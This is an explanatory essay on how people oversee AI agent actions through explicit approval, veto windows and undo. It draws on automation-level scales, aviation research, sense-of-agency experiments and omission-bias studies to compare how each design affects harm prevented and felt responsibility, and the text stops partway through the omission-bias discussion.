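# Active approval, veto windows and undo for AI agent actions

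## Three ways to let a person stop an AI agent's action

An AI agent uses an AI model to carry out actions on a person's behalf, such as sending messages, paying bills or changing files. A chatbot can draft an email for its user to send, but an agent can also send it, so its mistakes can reach other people directly. Developers who want a person to check for those mistakes have to decide when that person checks and what happens if they do nothing. The overseer is the person who can approve, stop or reverse an agent's action, and is often the agent's user.

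With explicit approval, the agent asks first and acts only if the overseer says yes. With a veto window, the agent announces what it is about to do, then does it after a set time unless the overseer stops it. With undo, the agent acts at once and the overseer can reverse the effects.

### One email under each design

Suppose a consultant asks an agent to send a client the figures for a project. The agent finds a spreadsheet with the right figures, attaches it to an email and writes a covering note. A second sheet in the file contains confidential data about other clients. The email is ready to send at two o'clock, but the consultant is in a meeting until three.

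With explicit approval, a request appears on her phone at two, and the email won't be sent unless she approves it. She can take as long as she likes to answer, unless the developer has set a deadline. When she comes out of the meeting, the request is still there, the file hasn't been sent, and the client has waited an hour. She can then open the attachment, find the second sheet and say no, or just glance at the covering note and say yes.

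With a ten-minute veto window, the notice at two states that the email will go out at 2:10. She has to act only if she wants to stop the email, and she has to do it before then. She doesn't see the notice in time, so the email goes out. By three o'clock, she can only use the notice to find out what has happened.

With undo, the agent sends the email at two, and a notice on her phone tells her it has been sent and gives her a button to reverse the action. She has to act quickly to limit the damage. If the agent shared the file through a link, she can withdraw access at three, though the client may have downloaded it by then. If the agent attached a copy, it is already in the client's mailbox and the button may do very little.

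The consultant said nothing for an hour each time, so the designs are best defined by the effect of her silence. Under explicit approval, silence blocks the action. Under a veto window, silence lets the action go ahead when the time expires. Under undo, the action has already happened, and silence leaves it in place. This is a better guide than the label on a button. For example, if a mail program's "undo" button works by holding a message for some seconds before sending it, the program has a veto window, because nothing has been sent yet.

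Silence is also ambiguous. During a veto window, the software can't distinguish a consultant who has read the notice and is happy with it from one who is in a meeting, so it sends the email in both cases. With explicit approval, it sends the email only if the consultant says yes. It still can't distinguish a silent consultant who objects from one who is absent, but that confusion causes a delay rather than a leak.

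Delay can do harm. If the email had been a warning that the client's payment system was failing, waiting an hour for explicit approval could have done more damage than sending a badly chosen attachment. Blocking by default is the cautious option only when wrongly doing nothing would do less harm than wrongly acting.

### Requests that expire

Developers can also put a time limit on an approval request, so a timer alone doesn't make something a veto window. A time limit is useful because a request left unanswered for days may refer to a file that someone has since changed, or to figures that the client no longer needs. Approving it late would then authorise something different from what the agent proposed.

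If the approval request expires after ten minutes, at ten past two, the agent treats the lack of an answer as a refusal and the file stays where it is. Under a veto window of the same length, the agent sends the file at ten past two unless the consultant has vetoed it. The consultant could see the same countdown on the same screen in both cases, so describing a product as having "a ten-minute timeout" leaves out whether the agent acts when the time runs out, which is the part that matters.

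Let *q* be the probability that the consultant responds within the ten minutes, and *r* the probability that, if she responds, she notices the confidential data and stops the email. With an approval request that expires into refusal, the data leaks only if she responds and misses the problem. If silence counts as a stop, the catch rate (the share of harmful actions that a reviewer stops) is therefore 1 − *q*(1 − *r*). With the veto window, she has to respond and also notice the data, so the catch rate is *qr*. The difference is 1 − *q*, the probability that she doesn't respond.

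If she responds four times out of five and notices the data half of those times, approval stops 60% of the harmful emails and the veto window stops 40%. Approval also blocks a fifth of the harmless ones, because no email goes out unless she responds. These numbers are invented, and they rest on the strong assumption that *r*, the chance that she notices the data, is the same under both designs. Someone who must answer every request may start to read them less carefully (approval fatigue), which would shrink approval's advantage. The veto window could even stop more harmful emails than approval if a consultant who rarely hears from the agent reads its notices properly. The response rate *q* can also change, because people often leave in place whatever takes effect without any action from them (the default effect).

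### The 1978 scale

The distinction between these designs is much older than AI agents. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how a person and a computer could share control of an underwater vehicle and its mechanical arms. Fully autonomous robots were not yet possible, so the practical question was how much control to give the computer. Sheridan and Verplank listed the possible arrangements in a table of ten levels.

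Their table ran to three pages, but most people know it from a ten-line condensation. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces this shorter version to criticise it. At level 1 the human does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a few, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it executes that suggestion if the human approves, which is explicit approval. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it executes automatically, which is the veto window. At level 7 it executes and then must inform the human. Above that it tells the human less and less, until at level 10 it acts and ignores the human.

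In the 1978 wording of level 6, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", but in the condensed wording that time is "restricted". A ten-minute veto window given to a consultant who is in an hour-long meeting would meet the condensed wording but not the original. Johnson and colleagues also point out that the original wording implies that a person is monitoring the computer and has a way to stop it, yet the table lists no stop function.

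Level 7 is the closest level to undo, but it isn't the same. A report after the fact tells the consultant that the file has gone, and the scale includes no way to get it back. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) makes this limit explicit in its own list of arrangements, which uses automated aircraft as the example. Under "inform", the supervisor hears what the subordinate has decided and done but has no power to override it. Undo restores that power after execution, so it needs its own definition.

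His other categories fit more closely. "Approval" means that the subordinate cannot proceed until the supervisor approves a plan. "Override" means that the subordinate can proceed, possibly after an agreed lag, until and unless the supervisor steps in. Override is a veto window if there is a lag and a stop button if there isn't. A stop button might help a consultant whose agent is halfway through sending two hundred emails, but it is no use for a single email that leaves instantly. Miller warns that the supervisor may not be able to intervene in time, and that a late intervention could make the system unstable.

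One reason to be careful with the scale is that Sheridan and Verplank meant it for "a single elemental decisive step", as their table's title put it, and an agent's job has many steps. Finding the spreadsheet, writing the note and sending the email are separate actions that need not all have the same design. Miller gives the example of an aircraft on a photography mission, where the supervisor might insist on approving how it gets airborne but leave the flight to the target entirely to the automation. Likewise, the consultant could let the agent search and draft freely and require her approval only before it sends the email.

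A higher number also does not reliably mean less human control. Johnson and colleagues ask who holds the power when one party filters the options and the other has no independent way of knowing what they were. Before the consultant sees any request, the agent has picked the file and the recipient, and it has usually written the description she will read. If that description is "Send project figures to client?", she gives her approval at level 5 without being told what the file contains. A veto notice that listed both sheets of the spreadsheet would give her more control, if she saw it in time, even though it is one level higher.

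It still matters whether an action goes ahead when the overseer doesn't respond. Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, separates weapons that a human must approve before an attack from weapons that give a human a restricted time to veto one. Part of his objection to the veto is that the attack goes ahead unless someone intervenes, which undermines presumptions in international humanitarian law that protect civilians. The stakes are much lower when an agent sends an email, but a veto window still lets the action go ahead if the overseer is unsure, distracted or absent. Sharkey also rejects mandatory approval, because operators come to trust the computer's suggestion and stop looking for evidence against it.

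### Consent and exception

Aviation researchers have an older pair of terms for much the same contrast. One of them, "management by consent", corresponds to explicit approval, in which the machine proposes an action and waits for the operator to agree. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) put 30 Boeing 757 pilots through eight descent scenarios to study whether operators can make informed decisions about the machine's proposals. They looked at time pressure, display design and the type of conflict. A pilot can consent to an action without understanding it, and his agreement looks the same from outside.

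"Management by exception" means that the machine works on its own and a person steps in when something seems wrong. Proposals for future air traffic control, for example, would let aircraft choose more of their own flight paths and leave the controller to handle the exceptions. The term is broader than "veto window", because the controller may get no announcement before each manoeuvre and no fixed period in which to object, and so has to notice problems unprompted. It also loosely covers undo, since the overseer again deals only with the cases that went wrong. The newer terms are more useful here because they distinguish stopping the file before it is sent from trying to retrieve it afterwards.

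### Feeling responsible and preventing harm

Psychologists have found that people tend to judge harm through inaction as less wrong than equal harm through action, which is called omission bias. The central questions about these designs are therefore whether people feel less responsible for a harm they failed to veto than for one they approved, and how each design affects the harm itself.

Felt responsibility and harm prevented are easy to confuse. Felt responsibility is how far the consultant regards the leak as hers to answer for, while harm prevented concerns what happens to the clients whose data is in the spreadsheet. If she approves the email at a glance, she may feel terrible about it. If she misses the veto notice because of her meeting, she may blame the agent, or whoever thought ten minutes was enough. In both cases, the same data has reached the same client. If she uses undo to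 withdraw a link before anyone has opened it, no data has leaked, even though she never authorised the email and may not feel that the mistake was hers.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), warns that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself ensure better outcomes, and that organisations should not use that human to deflect accountability for what the system does. If a company added an approval button that nobody had time to use properly, the button would stop few leaks, and the company could still blame the employee who approved the action.

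*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) reviewed research on airliners and reported that, as automation took over direct control, pilots took fewer incorrect actions but failed to intervene more often. The review covers automation in general, so it is only indirect evidence about veto windows. But a veto window similarly shifts the overseer's risk from approving a harmful action towards failing to stop one. If omission bias applies to missed vetoes, the overseer could feel less guilty even if just as many leaks occurred.

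Even a person who actively intervenes may not be able to stop an action. Olson recounts the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300-600 at Nagoya, which killed 264 people. The copilot had accidentally engaged a mode that made the aircraft try to climb away from the runway. The pilots tried to take back control from the autopilot, but they did not work out what it was doing, and the design at that time did not let them override it by pushing on the control stick.

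The two questions may still be connected, because an overseer who expects to answer for a leak has a reason to open the attachment. Only experiments can settle how strong that connection is and whether it differs between approving an action and not vetoing it. Nobody seems to have run an experiment with AI agents that compares how responsible people feel under the three designs. The available evidence comes from research on omissions and defaults, on the sense of agency (the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world), and on people who supervise other kinds of machines. Applying any of it to the consultant's email requires an inference.

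## What feeling responsible means and how it is measured

If the agent leaks the confidential sheet, the consultant might be responsible in one sense but not in others. She is causally responsible if something she did helped cause the leak, and morally responsible if she deserves blame for it. Felt responsibility is how responsible she feels for the leak, and ascribed responsibility is how responsible other people think she is. She is legally liable if a court could punish her or make her pay.

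A person can cause harm without deserving blame. A young child can cause an accident without having the capacities that moral responsibility requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* also gives the case of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. It is doubtful that they are to blame for it. The consultant would be in much the same position if she approved a request that said only "Send project figures to client?" and nothing had suggested to her that the file held anything else.

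People can also be wrong about their own part in an event. *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, which is about intentional action, describes a soldier in a firing squad, where one rifle conventionally holds a blank. He knows he pulled the trigger, but he can't be sure that he fired a real bullet or hit the prisoner. If he had the blank, he could feel responsible for a death his shot didn't cause. The soldier who did kill the prisoner could take comfort in thinking he had fired the blank.

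Other people often have even less evidence of who was responsible. The client sees only that the email came from the consultant's account and may blame her, even if the veto window opened and closed while she was in a meeting. Courts judge responsibility more formally. Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, notes that a verdict can draw on what defendants say they experienced but can also contradict it, as when a court convicts someone who pleaded not guilty. The law can also require someone who was not at fault to pay. In many countries, employers must compensate people for harm that an employee does at work, so the consultant's firm could be liable for a leak that none of its directors knew about.

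### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for what she did only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about it. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with the example of John, who presses a button on a wall. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm.

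John may need to be aware of four things to be blameworthy. The first is what he is doing: if he mistakes the button for a light switch, he doesn't know that he is starting a treadmill. The others are that the action is wrong (or what makes it wrong), that it could have bad consequences, and that he could do something else instead. Philosophers disagree about the details. Some think John must have foreseen the kind of injury Mary suffered, while others require only that he foresaw harm to somebody. A common requirement is only that he could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

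The consultant who approves the email at a glance knows that she is sending a file, but not that she is disclosing other clients' data, which is the part of her action that matters. If the request listed both sheets, she could no longer use that ignorance as an excuse.

Ignorance is also a weak excuse when it is the person's own fault. If John didn't bother to read a sign above the button saying that it started the treadmill, most philosophers would still blame him. Likewise, the consultant has little defence if the attachment was one tap away and she didn't open it.

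This reasoning is harder to defend if blame always requires awareness. John would then be at fault for not reading the sign only if he was aware, when he ignored it, that he was doing something wrong. Perhaps he wasn't, because he was thinking about lunch. His fault would then have to lie in an earlier moment when he knowingly did wrong, and there may be no such moment. Some philosophers accept that people therefore deserve blame much less often than we suppose. Others reply with the case of a babysitter who forgets about an infant's allergy and feeds the child the wrong food. She seems to be to blame even though she wasn't thinking about the allergy at the time, so perhaps stored knowledge is enough. Her case is hard to dismiss, and it resembles that of a busy overseer. The consultant may have built the spreadsheet herself and would have remembered the second sheet if asked.

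On one standard view, a person has control over what she does if she could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Harry Frankfurt's challenge to the idea that responsibility requires this ability. In his example, Jones decides on an action for his own reasons, while Black stands ready to make him do it if he shows any sign of backing out. Jones never does, so Black never intervenes. It seems that Jones couldn't have done otherwise and is still responsible, though critics doubt that the example removes all his alternatives. Something similar could happen with an agent if a bug made it send every email whatever the consultant answered. She couldn't have prevented the leak, but if she had read both sheets and said yes anyway, few people would blame her less because of the bug.

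### The feeling of having done something

A person can meet both conditions without feeling responsible, or feel responsible without meeting either. Psychologists have mostly studied this feeling through the sense of agency, which is narrower than felt responsibility. For example, a mother may feel responsible for a window that her son broke without any sense that she threw the ball.

The sense of agency has two layers. The feeling of agency is immediate and mostly goes unnoticed. Someone who presses a light switch and sees the light come on doesn't stop to work out who turned it on. The judgement of agency comes later, when she thinks about what happened and concludes that she did or didn't cause it.

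The best-known explanation of the feeling starts with how the brain controls movement. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it sends a copy to an internal model, which predicts the result. The brain then compares this prediction with the sensory input, and if the two match, the person experiences the movement as her own. Haggard points out that a perfect match leaves no signal, and it is unclear how the absence of a signal could produce a positive experience of having done something.

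People also reconstruct their part in events afterwards. Haggard describes a 2008 experiment in which he and Moore varied how reliably a keypress produced a tone. When a tone usually followed, people experienced their keypress as later, closer to when the tone would sound, even on trials without a tone. They must have been predicting it. When the tone was less likely, this shift appeared only if the tone sounded, so the tone had changed how people experienced a keypress they had already made.

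Prediction can contribute little to a sense of agency when an AI agent carries out the action. The consultant's brain can predict how the screen will feel under her thumb when she taps "approve", but it can't make a comparable prediction about a message that leaves a server ten minutes later. If she feels that she sent it, she has probably inferred this from what she knows. Under a veto window, she may not move at all. Whether people have a sense of agency over something they deliberately don't do is a separate question.

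### Asking people and timing them

Researchers can measure the judgement of agency by asking people to rate how much control they felt, or how far they caused an event. The wording matters because the consultant could say that she had little control over the leak and still hold herself responsible for it. The question can also seem odd when the answer is obvious, as when someone alone in a room presses a key that makes a sound and is asked, "Did you do that?"

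Researchers have therefore looked for indirect signs of the feeling, and the most common is intentional binding, the perceived shortening of the interval between an action and its effect. In the original experiment, which Haggard and colleagues published in 2002, people watched a rotating clock hand and pressed a key that sounded a tone 250 milliseconds later. They reported where the hand had been when they pressed the key or, in separate blocks, when they heard the tone. In control blocks, they pressed a key that made no sound or heard a tone they hadn't caused. When their keypress caused the tone, they judged the keypress to be slightly later and the tone slightly earlier than in the control blocks. Involuntary movements did not have this effect.

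Interval estimation is a quicker method in which people say how long the gap was. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024) used it in *Intentional binding* with 26 people in virtual reality. Participants first practised estimating the gap between two tones, with feedback on their errors. They then pressed a red button, heard a tone 200, 400 or 800 milliseconds later and typed in their estimate. In other blocks, they kept still while a virtual hand pressed the button or the button went down by itself. The average estimate was 271 milliseconds when they pressed the button themselves, 308 when it went down by itself and 335 when the virtual hand pressed it.

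The true average was 467 milliseconds, so people underestimated the gap even when they had done nothing. The evidence of agency is therefore the difference between their estimates when they pressed the button and when they watched it go down, not an underestimate alone.

Even the meaning of that difference is disputed, because the brain may draw any cause and its effect together in time, whether or not anyone intended the effect. In a 2019 experiment, Suzuki and colleagues found as much binding when people watched a virtual hand press the button as when they pressed it themselves. Wiesing and Zimmermann, who tried to replicate this, suspected that mixing short and long gaps had pulled everyone's guesses towards the middle and hidden a difference. They presented each gap length in its own run of trials and found a difference, but it was still there when they mixed the gaps again. A direct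 replication didn't reproduce the 2019 result either. This is good evidence that intention matters, but their explanation for the earlier result was probably wrong.

*On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues instead that binding comes from inferences about causes, and that any effect of intention that researchers have found was rather small. Binding may also be a poor guide to what people would report about themselves. In *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression*, participants' binding scores were not significantly related to their scores on a sense-of-agency questionnaire, among either patients or the comparison group. However, the questionnaire covered people's sense of control in general, so the two scores might have matched better if participants had rated the event they timed.

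### Giving an order to a computer

The user of an AI agent gives an instruction and the software carries it out. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) tested a very simple version of this in two online studies, reported in the October preprint *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*. In an earlier experiment by Pfister and colleagues, a leader's keypress cued a follower to press a second key. The leader showed binding for the follower's keypress, but neither person showed it for the effect of that keypress. Didion and colleagues adapted this experiment by replacing the follower with a computer.

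In Study 1, participants pressed a key and heard a beep. A synthetic voice then said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square on the screen moved that way. In half the trials, participants chose the direction with an arrow key and the voice repeated it. In the other half, they pressed the spacebar and the computer chose at random. After each trial, they estimated the length of one gap: keypress to beep, beep to voice, or voice to movement. Each person completed 120 trials, and the analysis covered 35 people.

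Participants judged the gap between their keypress and the beep to be shorter than it was, and the gap between the voice and the movement to be longer. Their average error for the gap between the beep and the voice was not significantly different from zero. In this study, people showed binding for the beep they had triggered but not for the computer's command or the final outcome. Whether they chose the direction made no difference.

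Didion and colleagues thought the beep came between the person and the computer, and that participants had no reason to care where the square went. For Study 2, they removed the beep and replaced the square with a ghost that won or lost ten points depending on whether it moved left or right. Participants again chose the direction or left it to chance. They estimated either the gap between their keypress and the voice or the gap between the voice and the movement. After 18 trials, they also rated how much they had caused the ghost's movement in the last round, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (entirely).

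This time, the 47 people in the analysis did show binding for the computer's command, underestimating the interval by an average of 42 milliseconds. They overestimated the gap between the command and the ghost's movement by an average of 31 milliseconds, which was not significantly different from zero. Choosing the direction still had no effect on binding, but it clearly affected the ratings. People mostly judged that they had caused the movement when they had picked the direction and won points, and mostly judged that they hadn't when the computer had picked it, whether they won or lost.

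Didion and colleagues conclude from this that designers who want people to take responsibility for what a computer does on their instructions can't rely on instinct and should make people stop and think. They suggest adding "friction", and an approval request is one form of it.

The ratings support that conclusion better than the timing does. Didion and colleagues used a regression to adjust the timing errors for the length of each gap, and the errors left after such an adjustment average about zero across all the trials. If one gap comes out short, the other has to come out long, which is probably why 42 and 31 are close to mirror images. The unadjusted errors apparently showed a similar pattern, but neither study had a condition in which people only watched. The results therefore show that binding was stronger for the computer's command than for the ghost's movement, but not whether there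 was any for the movement. Participants also never estimated the whole gap from their own keypress to the movement, which is the gap that connects their action to its outcome.

A more serious limitation for applying this to AI agents is that participants' specific commands almost never went wrong. Participants who had a choice took the points in more than 99% of trials, so Didion and colleagues excluded the few exceptions. Yoshie and Haggard found in 2013 that the sense of agency is weaker for predictable bad outcomes than for predictable good ones. The consultant's instruction does go wrong, so she may be slower than a winning player to conclude that she caused the outcome.

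Her instruction to send the figures also falls between the arrow key and the spacebar, because she chose the task and the recipient while the agent chose the file. A detailed approval request would move her closer to the arrow key by asking her to approve the agent's choice of file. If the ratings for ghosts also hold for spreadsheets, she would then be more likely to see the result as her doing. Didion and colleagues caution that they can't prove this for personal agents or for anything with serious consequences.

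### A partner who might step in

In Study 2, choosing the direction changed people's judgement but not binding. *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) reports a case in which the two changed in opposite directions.

Participants in Le and colleagues' online experiments watched a circle grow and pressed the spacebar to stop it. The longer they waited, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if the circle turned red before anyone stopped it. They played some rounds alone and some with Bobby, a smiling emoji introduced as an artificial partner that could also stop the circle. Bobby was a simple program that intervened on 30% of trials, and only after the circle had passed 80% of its maximum size. A tone sounded when the circle stopped, and the circle changed colour about a second later. Participants held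 down the spacebar for as long as they thought the delay between the tone and the colour change had lasted, then rated their control over the outcome on a slider from 1 to 100.

The analysis included 123 people in the first experiment and 102 in the second. The second experiment added rounds in which Bobby could watch but not act. The table shows the reproduced gap as a percentage of the real one, so a lower figure means stronger binding.

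| Condition | Control, experiment 1 | Control, experiment 2 | Reproduced gap, experiment 1 | Reproduced gap, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing alone | 68.7 | 71.6 | 98% | 89% |
| Bobby only watching | – | 69.7 | – | 87% |
| Bobby able to act | 63.5 | 62.0 | 91% | 84% |

These figures come only from trials in which the participant stopped the circle. Participants therefore felt less control over something they had done themselves, just because Bobby might have done it instead. When Bobby could only watch, participants' ratings hardly changed.

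The fall in rated control is modest, at five to ten points, but fairly convincing, because it appeared in both experiments and the combined evidence for it is very strong. The thesis *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners* describes a similar fall whether participants thought their partner was a human, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer.

The growth in binding is much less certain. Le and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a real difference than no difference. It was 2.3 in the first experiment and 3 for both combined, and by the convention they use, a figure between a third and 3 is inconclusive. Binding was also not significantly stronger when Bobby could act than when Bobby only watched.

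Le and colleagues suggest that people felt less in control because they had to guess what Bobby would do, which made their own decision harder. People could also leave the circle to Bobby, an option they lacked when alone. Those who stopped it themselves had chosen to do so, and other experiments have found that having a choice strengthens binding.

Participants rated how much control they had, not how responsible they felt. *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* (Dolan, 2026), PsyPost's account of the research, nevertheless reports that they felt less responsible for the outcome. The slider should also be treated with some caution as a measure of control, because participants gave themselves an average of 32 out of 100 even in rounds where they only watched the circle stop by itself.

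Bobby is not a very good stand-in for an AI agent either, because Bobby could help prevent a loss, whereas the consultant's agent is about to cause one. Bobby is more like a security filter that might catch the email if the consultant doesn't. If she knew about the filter, she might feel less in control even when she stopped the email herself.

### What it means to say that a design "reduces agency"

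Suppose a developer claims that a veto window reduces users' sense of agency compared with explicit approval. If users reacted as people did to Bobby, the claim would be true for their ratings but not for their binding. If they reacted as people did to the spacebar in Didion and colleagues' game, their ratings would fall and their binding would stay the same. The developer would therefore need to name the measure. They would also need to name the event, because a user can have a strong sense of agency over tapping a button, less over the agent's sending the email, and none over what the client does with the data.

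Neither measure would settle whether she feels less responsible for a missed veto. Her judgement is the better guide, because it is closer to what she will draw on when she decides whether to apologise to the client or open the next attachment. A developer can't learn much about either decision from a few dozen milliseconds of binding. It would be simpler to ask her how much she thinks she should answer for the leak, and to ask separately how much control she had and whether she caused it. If she was in a meeting when the window closed, she might rate her control and causal role low but her responsibility high, because she had set up the agent that morning and knew she would be busy at two.

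## Omission bias: why harm by inaction is judged less harshly

When a consultant lets a veto window run out instead of approving an email, the email is sent through an omission rather than an action. Omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful omission more leniently than an equally harmful action. Psychologists have studied it since the 1980s, though with scenarios about food and runaway trains rather than software.

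### A salad dressing with cayenne pepper

The best-known story about omission bias comes from *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991). John, the best player at a tennis club, will play the professional Ivan Lendl in the final of its tournament. The winner gets $20,000 and the runner-up $10,000. At dinner the night before, John remembers that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. If Ivan ate it, the stomach ache would probably keep him awake for much of the night and give John a chance of winning.

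In one ending, John recommends the house dressing before Ivan has chosen, and Ivan orders it. In another, Ivan orders it unprompted, and John says nothing, though he knows a warning would make Ivan switch. In a third, Ivan orders the Italian dressing, and John persuades him to switch to the house dressing. In all three, Ivan gets the stomach ache and John wins the match, as John wanted.

Spranca and colleagues asked 57 students to rate how immoral John was in each ending, on a scale from 0 to −100. Thirty-seven students (65%) consistently rated his silence as less bad than either recommendation, and only one rated it as worse.

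The same students read about Ellen, who sees a car accident and knows that Lyle, who lives in her town, caused it. She wants to protect him. In one version she tells the police that the other driver, Peter, failed to stop, and in the other she tells them nothing. The police fine Peter in both. This time 39 students rated her silence as less bad than her lie, by an average of about 28 points, and nobody rated it as worse.

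The students could easily have noticed that John's intention was the same in every ending. They saw the endings side by side, wrote out their reasons and were paid by the hour, so they had nothing to gain by rushing. About a third of them showed no consistent preference for the omission, and those who gave the endings equal ratings often said that John's intention was the same.

Whether the majority made a mistake is a philosophical question. Spranca and colleagues use the word "bias" because they think an act and an omission are morally equivalent when intention, knowledge and outcome are the same. They draw on the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who argued that the clearest difference between the two is the number of ways to do each. John has only a few ways to talk Ivan into eating the dressing and countless ways of not warning him, and it is hard to see why that number should matter morally.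 Other philosophers think the distinction does matter, mostly because of strong intuitions about particular cases. A reader who agrees with them can accept all the results here without calling the pattern a bias.

### Judging, choosing and punishing

Researchers use "omission bias" to describe a bias in judgements of wrongness and also a bias in choices, and people may show one without the other. To study choices, Spranca and colleagues asked 48 people to imagine deciding about a patient whose infection had a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage. A procedure would remove that risk but had a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. Other versions swapped the percentages, making the procedure the riskier option.

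Across all versions, participants rated doing nothing 16 points higher than treating, on a scale from −100 to 100. Most people still preferred the safer option. Participants favoured doing nothing in 13% of comparisons where treatment was safer, and favoured treatment in 2% of those where doing nothing was safer. Omission bias therefore led a minority to accept a greater risk of harm.

DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011) argue in *The Omission Strategy* that people choose omissions to protect themselves, because they expect others to condemn them less for an omission than for an action. In a money game, people chose omissions more often when a third party could punish them. On this view, someone who lets a harm happen may have thought less about right and wrong than about how to defend herself.

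People can also want a harsher penalty for a harmful act than for a harmful omission without judging the act morally worse. When the students in the tennis study imagined themselves on a jury, 34 wanted John to pay Ivan more for recommending the dressing than for keeping quiet, and 14 wanted him to pay the same for both. Ten of those 34 had not shown omission bias when they rated John's morality. They may have thought that a court should treat acts and omissions differently even if the two are equally bad. Spranca and colleagues note that very few American states had laws that punish people for failing to help someone in need.

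People can distinguish between harmful acts and omissions much more sharply when they choose a punishment than when they judge wrongness. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban (2012) gave 151 students pairs of stories about twelve offences, including theft, littering, cannibalism and an injury to someone who falls from a ladder. In each pair, one person committed the offence by acting and another by knowingly failing to act. The students rated the wrongness of each from 0 to 100 and set a prison sentence.

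On average, the students rated the omission as less wrong for all twelve offences, although the difference for marijuana use could have been due to chance. For the ladder injury, the wrongness rating fell from 20 for the act to 12 for the omission, and the average sentence fell from 7.3 months to 1.2. For the theft of $20, the rating halved and the average sentence fell from about two months to about a week. The sentences varied enormously, so a few very severe students probably had a large influence on the average sentences.

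The effect also depended on the order of the stories. It appeared for all twelve offences when students judged the omission first, but not for four of them, including euthanasia and littering, when students judged the act first. Perhaps someone who has just condemned an act finds it harder to excuse the matching omission. In ordinary life people rarely see both versions, and the consultant's client would hear about only one leak.

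### What happened when each person saw one ending

Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, therefore repeated the tennis and accident stories but showed each participant only one ending per story. They recruited 313 Americans online and preregistered the experiment, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. This guards against searching the results for anything that looks interesting.

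The table gives the differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. Positive numbers mean higher ratings for the act than for the omission. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and a range that includes zero means the data are compatible with no difference.

| What participants rated | Tennis final | Car accident |
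|---|---|---|
| Immorality | 0.45 (0.21 to 0.69) | 0.47 (0.24 to 0.69) |
| Responsibility | 0.53 (0.29 to 0.78) | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) |
| Causality | 0.27 (0.03 to 0.50) | 0.21 (−0.02 to 0.43) |
| Intent | 0.28 (0.04 to 0.52) | 0.58 (0.35 to 0.81) |
| Regret | −0.18 (−0.42 to 0.05) | −0.26 (−0.48 to −0.04) |

The results for immorality clearly replicate the original finding. Jamison and colleagues estimate that the original effects were much larger, at 1.21 and 1.46, but students in the original study compared the endings directly, and the change in design could explain much of the drop.

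Two of the labels in the table need explaining. "Responsibility" was the amount of money that Ivan or Peter should receive in compensation, which is closer to legal liability than to anything John or Ellen might feel. For "causality", participants rated how far they agreed that John understood that his behaviour would affect Ivan as it did, which is a question about John's knowledge. In the tennis story, these ratings correlated at 0.77 with the answers about intent, so participants seem to have treated the two questions as nearly the same.

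A less noticed result is that participants judged John more harshly for changing Ivan's mind than for making a recommendation before Ivan had chosen (*d* = 0.28), although both acts had the same aim and outcome. This difference was about as large as the one between speaking first and saying nothing (*d* = 0.30). Whether John speaks may matter less than whether he makes an otherwise harmless dinner harmful.

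### The average across studies

The tennis story is only one test, and studies of omission bias have given inconsistent results. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 49 effects from 21 samples in 13 articles and found an average effect of *g* = 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). Hedges' *g* is Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples.

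Suppose one person judges a harmful act and another judges the matching omission. With an effect of 0.45 standard deviations, the person judging the act would be harsher in about 62 of 100 such pairs, compared with 50 if there were no effect. This assumes that ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread for acts and omissions. On a 100-point scale where individual answers have a standard deviation of 25, roughly as in Jamison and colleagues' data, the average gap would be about 11 points.

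People would notice a gap of that size in the averages, but it would poorly predict any one person's opinion. In more than a third of the pairs, the person judging the omission would be harsher. The confidence interval is also wide. The person judging the action would be harsher in 54 pairs out of 100 at the lower end, which would hardly justify designing software around the effect, and in 71 at the upper end.

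The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. This fits the medical experiment, in which most people still chose the safer option. Some tests suggested publication bias, which arises when journals publish striking results and researchers don't submit the others. The effect remained after most corrections for this bias, though it may be smaller than first estimated.

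The estimate also seems to depend on how researchers analyse the data. An earlier summary of the project by Yeung, in *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, also covered 21 samples from 13 articles but gave an average of 0.80 with one statistical model and 0.74 with another. We can reasonably be confident that people are more lenient towards omissions on average, but much less confident about the size of the difference.

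### Why people might excuse inaction

Many participants say John's silence did not cause the stomach ache. Of the 26 students in the original tennis study who showed omission bias and gave clear answers about causation, 22 said that John played a larger causal role when he spoke and that this justified their ratings. In the silent ending, Ivan chose the dressing himself, and people often discount one cause when another is obvious.

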